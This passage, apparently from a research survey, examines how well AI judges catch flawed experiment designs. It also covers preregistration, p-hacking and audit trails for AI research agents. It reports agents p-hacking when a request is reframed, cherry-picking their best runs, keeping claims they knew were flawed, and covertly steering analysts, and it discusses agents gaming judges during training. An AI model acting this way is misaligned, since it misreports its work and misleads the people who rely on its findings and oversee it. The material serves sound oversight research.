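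When a model judges a pair correctly in only one order, it is often the order that shows the original first. The researchers have no firm explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed version first affects how a model judges the original. Even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the original came second. A developer can at least detect this problem by asking in both orders and counting neither answer if the two differ.

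Models judged more accurately when allowed more reasoning, though the gains were smaller at higher settings. But Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their best settings. The test didn't include the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so today's best judges may do somewhat better.

### Why judges prefer the flawed design

The researchers read the models' reasoning in cases where they chose the flawed design, and found seven recurring errors:

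- The judge takes detail for rigour. One model preferred a design that leaked information because it openly disclosed the leak, while the other design left the procedure unspecified.
- The judge takes convention for validity, and accepts a choice because it is common in the field.
- The judge repeats the flawed design's own rationale as if it were evidence.
- The judge notices the flaw but doesn't give it enough weight against smaller faults in the other design.
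- The judge contradicts itself. One model objected when a design left failures out of a success rate, then praised the same choice when the order changed.
- The judge applies a real principle of method in the wrong place or the wrong direction.
- The judge relies on a supposed memory of the original paper instead of the text in front of it.

Suppose the edited honesty plan gives the control copy no extra training, "to preserve a clean baseline, as is standard". A judge could accept the stated reason or the appeal to standard practice. It could also notice that the two copies no longer get the same amount of training, but decide that the other plan's vague description of the 500 questions is a worse flaw. That judge knows enough about method to reject the edited plan, and its only mistake is in comparing the two flaws.

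An agent can easily add detail, familiar phrasing and a stated rationale to any plan. It is less clear how much admitting weaknesses changes a score. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that Claude models from Opus 5 onwards list honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 50 to 67% of their reviews of whole papers, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6. But when the researchers deleted the statements about limitations from 21 papers, the scores from two GPT models and Opus 5.5 fell by only about one percentile point on average. That drop could be due to chance, so the praise seems to have had little effect on the scores.

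A judge's memory of a paper can also affect its verdict. In the same study, Opus 4.6 stated in 11 reviews that it recognised the paper, and it recommended acceptance in all 11. The conference had rejected three of these papers, and a fourth had been withdrawn by its authors.

### Prompts that recovered accuracy

Since judges often know about the relevant flaw, Ebadian and colleagues tested four changes to the prompt meant to direct the judges' attention to it. They used 896 pairs that at least one of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had got wrong.

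Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both judged more accurately when told that one design contained a planted flaw and asked which one. Naming the type of flaw produced the largest further gain. Without any hint of tampering, giving the judge separate critiques of both designs, sorted into critical, notable and minor concerns, also helped, especially for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 did best with all three kinds of help, while Gemini gained nothing more once it knew the type of flaw.

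The size of these gains is uncertain. The researchers chose these pairs because a model had failed on them, and a second attempt with the old prompt would probably have gotten some right by chance. That effect doesn't explain why naming the type of flaw helped more than saying only that a flaw existed.

A developer scoring an agent's plan doesn't know whether it contains a flaw, or which type. The closest substitute for knowing is to ask the judge about each type in turn, but a judge told to look for leakage may report it in a sound plan. In proof checking, a prompt that demanded stricter grading made GPT-5.2 reject too many correct proofs. The separate critiques are more realistic because they don't require knowing the flaw in advance.

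*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) gave six models a published paper on recognising gestures from drone video and asked them to examine how it had tested its system, including for data leakage. The paper had apparently used footage of the same people in both its training and test sets, and all six models identified the problem. But this was only one paper, and the gesture system's near-perfect accuracy, about 99% on data from six people, was a warning sign that a judge reading only the plan wouldn't have.

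### Scoring one design alone

A training reward usually scores one piece of work on its own, without a slightly worse copy for comparison. To test this, Ebadian and colleagues showed judges one design at a time and asked for a soundness score from 0 to 100. They averaged three scores for each design and counted a pair as correct if the original's average was higher than the flawed copy's, with half credit for a tie. Chance is 50%, so the fair comparison is with accuracy in single presentations.

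On a sample of 1,000 pairs, every model did 4 to 19 points worse when it scored the two items separately than when it compared them. Opus 5 was still the best at 68.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.6%. Opus 4.6 lost the least, probably because separate scoring removes the order effect that had hurt it in comparisons. Rubrics written for each item didn't close the gap. Whether a model got a pair right by scoring was only weakly correlated (0.17 to 0.26) with whether it got that pair right by comparison.

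At 68.8%, the flawed plan gets the higher score in nearly a third of pairs, ignoring ties, so an agent that learned to avoid a serious flaw would often lose reward for it. Training averages over many attempts, so a weak signal can still push an agent in the right direction if the errors are random, but the seven errors above aren't. If a judge consistently prefers plans that cite common practice, averaging over more plans only makes that preference clearer to the agent.

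A judge that ranks the sound design higher 68.8% of the time can sort single designs correctly about 64% of the time at best, if sound and flawed designs are equally common and their scores follow two bell curves of equal width. This allows a rough comparison with the earlier worked example, in which a judge was right about soundness 78% of the time. In the optimistic version of that example, sound studies reached true conclusions 80% of the time and unsound ones 40%. Passing only the studies this judge calls sound would then raise the share of true conclusions by 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 11 for the 78% judge.

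The true figure could be higher or lower. Scores also vary with the topic, so it is harder to set one pass mark for all designs. But many real flaws are more obvious than a 2% edit, and this benchmark left out the easy ones.

Developers could instead have an agent write several plans for the same question and ask a judge to compare them in pairs. Judges are better at comparing, but they were tested on pairs that differ in one small respect, while plans written separately differ in many. The researchers used small edits because it is hard to say which of two independent designs is sounder overall.

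### Finding errors in whole papers

When an AI judge evaluates a whole paper, it has to find a flaw before it can assess how serious the flaw is. The best-known tests of this used models that newer ones have since replaced.

For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) made 713 altered copies of machine learning papers, each with a planted error that undermined one of the paper's main claims. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the errors, and some papers appear twice, once with an error from each model. The researchers discarded any error that the model that wrote it could easily find again. Five models then read the copies and listed up to ten suspicious passages in order of importance. GPT-5 did best, and its list included the planted error in 39.1% of the copies. The passage a model ranked first contained the planted error only 5 to 10% of the time. These figures are low partly because the researchers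 had discarded the easily found errors, which included nearly all of those GPT-5 wrote.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) comes closest to testing whether AI judges can tell if a paper's results support its claims. Dycke and Gurevych edited 133 published papers so that the argument no longer held. For example, they turned a correlation into a causal claim, added a conclusion that no experiment supported, or weakened a result but kept the conclusion that depended on it. They also made copies with harmless changes, such as replacing British spelling with American.

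The researchers tested automatic reviewers, which ran on models such as GPT-4.1, and found that they reacted no more to the broken arguments than to the harmless changes. The overall score, the share of positive comments and the number of comments on soundness did not differ significantly between the two. When the researchers simulated a reviewer that did notice the errors, all three measures changed, so the test could have detected an effect. But they had asked for an ordinary review, and Xi and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models find more errors when asked specifically to look for them.

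Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested their AI reviewer, ProReviewer, on 115 of these edited papers. It keeps a log of claims to verify, open questions and notes, and must cite log entries for each criticism. Using a small model, it reported 27% of the planted errors, compared with 21% for the best alternative, which used a model about fifty times larger. ProReviewer logged some of the other errors but left them out of its review, much as the judges of paired designs noticed a flaw and then chose the design anyway. A developer who reads only the final verdict would miss these errors. The researchers tested openly available models, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial ones.

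*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 real errors that the papers' own writers had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors, but only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. SPOT has little to do with experimental method, because only 2 of the errors concern the set-up of an experiment, while 37 are in equations or proofs and 27 are duplicated images.

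Newer models tend to find more errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single call to a newer model caught more than half of 29 proof errors from SPOT. Those errors come only from mathematics and computer science papers, and the grading was different, so the figure isn't comparable with o3's 21.1%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), GPT-5.5 found 71 of 100 planted errors, and all the general-purpose models together found 91. Being newer or reasoning for longer didn't always help, as Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking found 52 and the older, cheaper Sonnet 4.6 found 60.

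Combining several judges catches more flaws but also combines their false alarms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.4 made few criticisms, and about 94% of them held up, but it raised only 27% of the points on the human reference list. The Claude Opus models raised 38 to 39% of those points, and 71 to 76% of their criticisms held up. A process reward based on GPT-5.4's criticisms would rarely penalize a sound study but would let most flawed ones through.

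Judges do better when there is a definite right answer. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in formulas, calculations, tables and references. It found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and people confirmed 83.2% of the 316 problems it reported in published papers. The researchers told it not to comment on experimental design, which they regarded as subjective. For a process reward, a judge can therefore already mark formulas, calculations, tables and references fairly well, but the study didn't test whether it can mark design decisions such as the choice of a control.

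Spotting a flaw in an experiment can also require comparing passages that are far apart. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested a reviewer called OpenAIReview, which keeps a running summary as it reads. It found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the planted errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than a single prompt did. It found hardly any more of the altered symbols in formulas (47.3% against 45.8%), which a judge can often spot without reading the rest of the paper.

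### Planted flaws and an agent's own flaws

Nearly all of these figures are for planted flaws. In *Tampered ML*, Opus 4.6 wrote the flaws and Claude models did most of the checking, so the benchmark probably lacks kinds of flaw that these models don't recognise. A high score could therefore mean only that judges recognise the mistakes that similar models think of. The human checks help only with the flaws that are included, because a person reviewing a pair can't see what the benchmark leaves out.

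The comparison test also never pairs two sound designs, so it doesn't measure how often a judge reports a fault that isn't there. Such errors matter a great deal when a plan has fifty steps and one fault can fail it. In real oversight, an agent's plan might have several flaws or none, and the judge has no corrected version to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues therefore regard their figures as optimistic, although they also removed easy pairs, which lowers the scores.

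None of the designs came from an agent trained to please the judge. Such training favours the flaws a judge misses, so accuracy measured on a fixed set of pairs probably wouldn't hold up during training. The researchers also didn't test whether models put these flaws into their own experiments, or whether they judge their own plans as reliably as other people's. They add that some choices can't be settled on paper, because running both designs may be the only way to find out which is better.

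## What does fixing the plan in advance add?

The judges in *Tampered ML* read plans that nobody had carried out yet. Even a sound plan gives little protection if the researcher can change it after seeing the results. With preregistration, the researcher records the hypotheses, design and analysis before seeing the data, in a form that others can read and the researcher can't edit.

### Twenty analyses and one finding

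Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. If there is no real effect, a single test therefore has a 5% chance of a false finding, provided the researcher chose it before looking at the data.

Suppose the extra training in the honesty experiment does nothing. The agent sorts the 500 questions into twenty topics, such as money and health, and compares the two copies on each topic separately. If the twenty tests are independent,

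P(at least one false finding) = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

With five topics the chance would be 23%, and with sixty it would be 95%. The agent can now report that the training makes the model lie less about money. That conclusion would be false, even though the agent's data and arithmetic are correct.

A reader who knew about the twenty tests could correct for them by dividing the 5% threshold by twenty. Requiring each test to reach 0.25% brings the chance of any false finding back to just under 5%. But a reader who sees only the money result has no reason to make this correction.

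P-hacking means trying analyses until one is significant. Analyses of the same data usually overlap more than the twenty topics do, so each extra one adds less risk of a false finding, but researchers can combine many small choices. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* describes a 2011 simulation by Simmons and colleagues of five choices common in psychology, such as switching between two outcome measures or adding more participants. Together, these choices raised the chance of a false finding from 5% to over 60%.

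The same error can occur when the researcher reports an analysis without deliberately searching for a good one. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give an example in which an agent picks one of two analyses and is more likely to pick the first when its result looks better. If p is the first analysis's p-value, the agent picks it with probability 1 − p. With no real effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent picks the first analysis half the time. Among those cases, the share with a p-value of 0.05 or less is

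(0.05 − 0.05²/2) / 0.5 = 0.0975

This mild preference nearly doubles the rate of false findings.

An agent that tests many unlikely ideas does much worse. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 hypotheses were true, and about two-thirds of the positive conclusions from sound studies were true. If an agent tried twenty analyses of each hypothesis and so reported an effect for 64% of the false ones, it would produce about 576 false findings. Even if it detected every true effect, only 15% of its positive conclusions would be true.

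### What a judge can see with the plan

Two agents could submit identical reports saying that the training reduces lying about money. One wrote in advance that it would test only money questions, because the company's customers are banks. The other tried twenty topics and reported only this one. The first report is reasonable evidence and the second is close to worthless, but a judge can't tell them apart by reading them.

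With the plan, the judge can see which analysis the agent chose beforehand, whether any planned measurement is missing from the report, and whether the agent predicted a pattern or explained it afterwards. The judge can look for signs that the results influenced a choice by comparing the plan with the report, which is much closer to a crisp task than guessing at how the agent reached that choice.

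Judging whether the plan itself is sound remains as hard as it was in *Tampered ML*.

### How closely researchers follow their plans

Medicine has the longest experience with public plans. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. At first it required very little information, not even the main outcome a trial would measure. Maziarz nevertheless reviews some evidence that registration helped. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that large trials funded by the US heart, lung and blood institute were more likely to report no effect after 2000, when registration became mandatory. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) compared economics experiments with and without a detailed analysis plan and concluded that a sufficiently detailed plan can meaningfully reduce p-hacking.

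But researchers often depart from their plans without telling anyone. Claesen and colleagues (2021) examined 27 early preregistered studies in psychology and found that only one reported all its deviations. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared the plans and papers for 300 psychology studies and found that plans often lacked methodological detail and undisclosed deviations were frequent. In an earlier study, the same group found that about half of preregistered psychology studies left out at least one hypothesis they had registered. The retracted paper by Protzko and colleagues also misreported what its researchers had registered.

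Researchers also can't register decisions they don't know they are making. Van Drimmelen and colleagues (2024) observed that researchers running a preregistered medical trial in the Netherlands made some choices without considering alternatives.

Some deviations from a plan improve a study. If the plan assumes that the two copies finish training normally and one of them crashes, following the plan exactly would be foolish. Lakens argues that researchers should sometimes depart from a plan to make the conclusion more valid. The important question for a judge is whether the researchers report the change and explain why they made it. Human reviewers rarely have time to compare a plan with a paper line by line, but an AI judge could do it for every study.

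### Registering a bad test

Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue that results are credible when a theory explains a phenomenon well, and that registering a plan doesn't improve the theory. For example, an agent could register 500 questions so easy that neither copy lies on any of them, follow its plan exactly and learn nothing.

Hardwicke and Wagenmakers make the narrower claim that preregistration reduces bias to the extent that it limits a researcher's choices, so even a partial plan helps somewhat. Lakens adds that a plan lets others assess whether a test could have shown the claim to be false. On this view, a judge who reads the plan for the 500 easy questions can see that the test was useless, even though the plan didn't prevent it. Rubin replies that plans help with this only if researchers may not deviate from them, and that there are other ways to show research integrity.

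Maziarz makes a stronger objection, which he calls "pre-hacking". Results often depend on small design choices, and experienced researchers can guess which ones favour the answer they want. A drug company can register a trial that compares its drug with a sugar pill rather than with a placebo that mimics the drug's side effects, which would make the benefit look smaller. It can also plan to enrol only the patients most likely to benefit, and it can do both without departing from the registered plan.

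He also argues that honest teams can together produce a misleading literature. If twenty teams test a treatment that does nothing, on average one will get a false finding, even if they all registered the same design. Because journals reward novelty, the teams will choose different designs, and their results will conflict even more than chance predicts.

Maziarz accepts that a strict plan makes an individual study more credible, but his argument is about whole fields. A company running many agents is in a better position than a field because it can keep all their plans in one register and count how many agents tested the same idea. Counting wouldn't correct for differences between designs, but the company could also approve several reasonable designs in advance, run them all and report the whole range of results.

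### How AI agents use their freedom

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock market data and the same six hypotheses. The agents differed substantially in how they measured the same thing, much as human researchers do, so an agent aiming for a particular result has many defensible ways to reach it.

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use these routes to find significant results. They ran 640 sessions in which the two coding agents reanalysed data from published political science papers that had found little or no effect. With ordinary instructions, the agents' estimates stayed close to the published ones, and the agents refused direct requests to p-hack. But they searched through analyses systematically when the researchers presented the same request as a way of reporting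 uncertainty. Later papers sometimes overstate the study's findings by citing it as evidence that agents p-hack without human direction.

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked four frontier agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. The request invites a search, since a null result is hardly compelling, but people often ask for interesting findings. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data.

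In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told agents to pick the defensible analysis whose result best fit a hypothesis about immigration and support for social policy. The estimates hardly moved. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, and the plausible ranges overlapped. But Claude Code's verdict on the hypothesis often flipped, mostly in runs where its plan had no rule for what would count as support. In one run, it loosened its threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. A plan for the honesty experiment should therefore state in advance how large a fall in lying would count as success.

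Models also don't treat all bad practices alike. In *生成AIは研究不正をどこまで拒否するのか*, Kawahara and Iwase (2026) asked chatbots to remove inconvenient data points after a test had failed. Claude consistently refused, ChatGPT complied 30% of the time and Gemini more than 80%. All three complied at least 75% of the time with a subtler request to keep adding data until the result became significant.

Some AI research agents cheat without being asked. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* describes tests of two agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, by Nihar Shah's group at Carnegie Mellon University. The agents sometimes ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome.

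Other agents have been more honest than people expected. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), 7 of 11 collaborators thought the agent would p-hack or cherry-pick, but the agents in the two case studies dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, and an agent trained on a judge's marks would have a new reason to search for an analysis that scores well.

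### Rerunning the agent to measure its bias

A company could let the agent explore freely and correct the result afterwards. Gunsilius and colleagues propose a method that works only because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the data:

1. The agent finishes its analysis and hands over the code and a p-value, p.
2. The researchers run this code on many random subsamples of the data, and separate those that give a p-value no larger than p from the rest.
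3. They rerun the agent from the original prompt on subsamples from both groups, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.

If the agent chooses the analysis in a share a₁ of the favourable subsamples and a₀ of the others, then

corrected p = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

Suppose the agent reports p = 0.03 and chooses the same analysis in 60% of favourable subsamples but only 25% of the others. The corrected value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.2425), or about 0.07, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If the two shares were equal, the p-value would stay at 0.03.

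In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to close to 5%. The method also doesn't rely on the agent to report whether it searched for a result. In one reanalysis, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

Repeating the agent's work is slow, since choosing an analysis sometimes took 157,000 times as long as running it. The method also depends on the agent truthfully describing the analysis it ran and correctly recognising when two analyses match. Training against a judge could make those descriptions less truthful. The correction deals only with choices that depend on the data, so it doesn't fix a bad design.

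### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration normally works because the data don't exist when the researcher writes the plan. In research on language models, the researcher can get the data in minutes. An agent could run the honesty experiment twenty times, find the version that works and then register its result as a prediction.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop an experiment on current models and then commit to running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks where they knew the effect was absent. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, presumably all written by people, were AI-written. In the other, models read food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was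 lower about half the time.

The researchers tried 11 configurations, which varied the prompt wording, the randomness of the model's output and similar settings. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. They then tested whether the hack still worked on the next model released. Across 20 models, it failed in 73.9% of cases on the reviews and 72.7% on the diaries. The failure rate stayed above 60% when the researcher picked the configuration strategically, and at 50% or more when the eligible models all came from one company.

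They also preregistered their own test. Seven configurations had hacked the previous model, and six of them failed on the first eligible model released afterwards.

The 53% threshold is low, since a model guessing at random would reach it on 100 pairs of days about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose it to detect small shifts, but some of the blocked hacks were probably lucky results that didn't recur. Preregistration should block lucky results too, though they are weaker evidence about whether deliberate manipulation carries over between models. More than a quarter of the hacks did carry over, and people who build successive models in similar ways should expect some shared weaknesses.

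An agent in training can't wait months for a reward. A company could get similar protection by withholding one of its own models from the agent until the agent had committed to a plan, much as Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark from their research agents.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for preregistering experiments on AI agents, whoever runs them. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull someone's estimate towards it. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. Her template asks for the exact model and full prompt, the rules for handling refusals, and how many prompts the researcher tried in pilot tests. The number of pilot prompts matters because a researcher may have tried fifteen and registered the one that gave the expected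 result. In the honesty experiment, an agent runs tests on a model, so its plan should include all of these details.

### Study contracts

Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, extend the idea of a plan to something that a program can check. Their "study contract" fixes eight things before the research agent starts:

| Part of the contract | What it might fix in the honesty experiment |
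|---|---|
| Question and scope of the claim | Whether the training reduces lying in this model, on these questions |
| Data | The exact training conversations and the 500 questions |
| Arms | The changed copy and the control copy |
| Measures and decision rules | How to count lies and refusals, and what difference counts as success |
| Expected runs | Five repeats with both copies |
| Required evidence | Every answer from both copies, with and without pressure |
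| Approval | The person who authorised the study |
| Rules for adapting | What the agent may change if something goes wrong |

The agent can read the contract and propose changes, but it can't approve them. The system stores a digest of the approved version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. A program compares the contract with records of what the agent did, and this check is reliable only if the agent can't rewrite those records.

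Listing the expected runs in advance keeps failed runs from being left out. If the contract calls for 24 runs and 20 succeed, the agent has to account for all 24, and retries don't add to the total. A judge who sees only the 20 results may find nothing wrong with them. But if lying fell by an average of 18 percentage points in those 20 runs and would not have fallen at all in the other four, the average over all 24 would be 15 points. Waks and Glocker require the contract to say beforehand how to treat missing runs, though the method doesn't always have to be dividing by 24.

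They also argue that no judge can settle some questions from the output alone. Suppose a submission has no file of refusal counts. One contract requires the file for the claim and another makes it optional, so the submission is unacceptable under the first and acceptable under the second. A judge who sees only the submission has to treat the two cases alike. If the judge rejects it with probability r, the judge is right with probability r under the first contract and 1 − r under the second, which averages 50% whatever r is.

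This is logically correct, but it covers only requirements that come from the contract. A judge who understands the honesty experiment should want the refusal counts even if the contract doesn't require them. If the people who approved the contract forgot about refusals, a study could comply with it fully and still mislead the company. Waks and Glocker acknowledge that their check measures compliance with the approved study and doesn't show that a result is true.

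### Eighteen judges and eight planted faults

Waks and Glocker wrote eight pairs of study packages, each with one clean version and one with a planted fault. They showed the packages one at a time to 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the approved contract. Each model could report a fault, call the package clean or abstain.

| Planted fault | Judges who reported a fault, out of 18 |
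|---|---|
| Six faults that left a contradiction in the package, such as unequal training for the two arms or a claim broader than the evidence | 16 to 18 |
| No statement of how the researchers split and grouped the data | 2 |
| A required measurement file missing | 1 |

A simple program with access to the contracts caught all eight faults and wrongly blocked none of the clean packages.

Waks and Glocker acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. The program had the approved contract and a rule written for the fault, while the judges had neither. The judges' instructions listed both kinds of missing item as possible faults, but also included the principle that absence of evidence isn't evidence of a defect, and the judges were to abstain when they lacked information. Most of the judges who missed those faults probably did the right thing given what they knew, and none of them called a faulty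 package clean. They also abstained on 63 of the 144 clean cases.

The researchers also wrote all the packages and faults themselves, and eight pairs is a very small sample, however many judges read them. The paper is a preprint and hasn't been peer reviewed. The researchers propose giving judges and programs the same information, but they haven't run that test. For now, the result supports only the conclusion that judges easily notice contradictions and rarely report missing items when nobody tells them what should be there. A developer could partly fix this by giving the judge the plan.

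One experiment suggests that a person who approves an agent's plan may add little independent judgement. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes the experiment, in which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts work with Claude Code on a fictional farm programme. The researchers had secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options on each of four choices of method. The analysts picked the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When an analyst had already stated a different preference, the agent changed that preference in 60% of cases. Because both options were reasonable, the experiment doesn't show that analysts would approve a bad plan.

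### Fixing the rules for changing the plan

A rigid plan can damage research, because good researchers learn from what they see. If the control copy in the honesty experiment failed to train properly, an agent that had to follow its original plan would waste the rest of its runs. Waks and Glocker propose fixing the rules for adapting instead of the exact steps. The contract lists which decisions may depend on results, what range of settings the agent may search, and when it must stop.

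For example, the contract could let the agent retry a crashed run once and halve the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) for both copies if either fails to train. It could forbid the agent from changing the 500 questions after seeing any answers. To do something else, the agent could ask to amend the contract, or go ahead, label the result exploratory and make a weaker claim. A judge would then check whether each change was within the rules, without having to decide from scratch whether it was reasonable.

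Waks and Glocker's software so far handles only the admission of new attempts and retries, in one test run. They have specified rules for early stopping and several other cases but haven't implemented them. They warn that an agent rewarded for claims that satisfy its contract could propose narrow, trivially easy studies. It could also write adaptation rules so broad that they permit almost any path, and the person approving the contract would have to notice this.

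## What must the record of the work show?

Waks and Glocker's check of a study contract is only as good as the record of what the agent did. Drug companies, chemical laboratories and hospitals have long had to keep such records. An audit trail is a chronological record of someone's actions that they can't alter afterwards.

### What regulated laboratories must log

In the 1970s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found fabricated data at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which ran animal safety studies for many manufacturers. The agency's good laboratory practice rules, in force since 1979, were partly a response. They require staff to record observations promptly and to date and sign each entry. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and give a reason. The FDA's 1997 rule on electronic records, known as Part 11, requires computer systems to log the date and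 time automatically whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record, and to keep the old value readable after a change.

The rules also require each laboratory to have a quality assurance unit, independent of the people running the study, that keeps a list of all the laboratory's studies, inspects the work and compares the final report with the raw data. In clinical trials, hospitals keep the patients' original records. The international guideline on good clinical practice says that the company paying for a trial should not have exclusive control of the data, because it could then make changes that nobody would detect.

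If a chemist tests a drug sample six times, deletes five failing results and reports the sixth, a working audit trail still shows inspectors all six tests and the five deletions. But if a technician writes down a rat's weight without weighing the rat, the entry looks like any other. An inspector might catch this indirectly, for example if the technician was on leave that day. A badly designed study can also comply fully with the rules, because they mostly concern how a laboratory conducts and records its work.

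### Complete, true and relevant

A good record has three properties, and each can fail on its own:

| Property | How it could fail in the honesty experiment | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The record is complete | The agent trained the copies twenty times and logged five | The computing cluster's own list of jobs |
| The record is true | The agent typed 12% into the results file without computing it | Recomputing the figure from the saved answers |
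| The record supports the claim | The changed copy lies less only because it refuses to answer | Reading the answers and knowing that refusals matter |

A complete record is easier to get from an AI agent than from a technician, because every command the agent gives passes through software that can log everything and store the log where the agent can't write. The log only partly ensures that the record is true. It can prove that a program ran and printed a lie rate of 12%, but not that the program counted lies correctly. Showing that the record supports the claim is hardest because it depends on the subject, and no logging system can do it.

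Outsiders often can't examine any of this. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, looked at what the developers of 24 automated research systems had published. The developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but execution traces or random seeds for only 38%. Random seeds are the numbers that fix a program's chance choices, and others need them to reproduce a run.

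### What researchers found in agents' records

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how agents reason through research, covering more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. In some domains the agent mostly had to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. In others it had to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify unknown metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for colour changes.

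They then took a sample of the traces (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment. The model also drew links between steps, such as a piece of evidence that contradicts a hypothesis. Each label had to include a quotation from the trace, and a program checked that the quotation was really there. The researchers then searched the resulting graphs for patterns:

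| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 68% is the share of traces in which the agent ignored evidence, so it doesn't show how much of their evidence agents ignored. The 26% is a share of all traces, probably including some in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it doesn't show that agents ignored three refutations in four. Unused evidence was more common in the procedural domains (82%) than in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%), and an agent following a fixed procedure may have little to revise.

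The labels seem fairly reliable. On 25 traces, the model agreed with human experts 95.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. But an expert had repeatedly adjusted the instructions until the labels matched their own reading, which may have raised the agreement. The labels also cover only what the agent wrote, so an agent that changed its mind without writing it down and ran a different test would look as though it had updated nothing.

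The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have since replaced. A more recent study suggests that part of the problem persists. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence* (2026) tested whether agents' answers follow the data by changing the data. One version shuffled or renamed entries, another removed the evidence for the correct answer, and a third reversed that evidence. Shuffling or renaming entries, which should not affect the answer, changed it no more often than rerunning the agent did (98% agreement in both cases). When the evidence was removed, the agents noticed, but the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. Agents often gave the same answer even when the evidence was reversed.

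The test of the Claude agents used only 18 tasks from one benchmark and 4 from another, with three runs of each. An agent may also be right to keep an answer it has other reasons to believe. Still, this method tests whether the evidence affected the conclusion, which is hard to tell from a record. A company could try it on the honesty experiment by swapping the labels on the two copies' results. If the agent still concludes that the extra training reduces lying, it didn't base that conclusion on the results.

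Newer agents also often find a serious fault in their work but report the result anyway. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* covers 800 trajectories, from eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks. A judge found this failure in 82.5% of the trajectories. One agent claimed that its simple model for forecasting a building's energy use beat a neural network by 22.4%. The neural network had barely learned anything, and the agent's own review called the headline finding "uninterpretable". The agent still left the 22.4% figure in the opening of its abstract and didn't retrain the network.

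The true rate may be lower than 82.5%. The researchers told the judge to find 25 to 40 distinct issues in each trajectory, which could lead it to report trivial or doubtful ones. In earlier rounds, they had found that a judge without such requirements focused on whatever stood out near the end of a transcript.

### Why a judge has to rerun calculations

One of these agents compared weather forecasting models. Its program calculated an average error over a grid of 240 longitudes and 121 latitudes, but divided by the number of latitudes instead of longitudes. This inflated every error by a factor of √(240/121), or about 1.41. The agent reported an error of 37.9 metres (a standard measure of pressure forecasts) instead of about 26.9. Because the mistake affected all the models equally, the ranking was right and nothing in the report looked strange. A judge could find the mistake by recalculating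 the figure, or perhaps by reading the code very closely.

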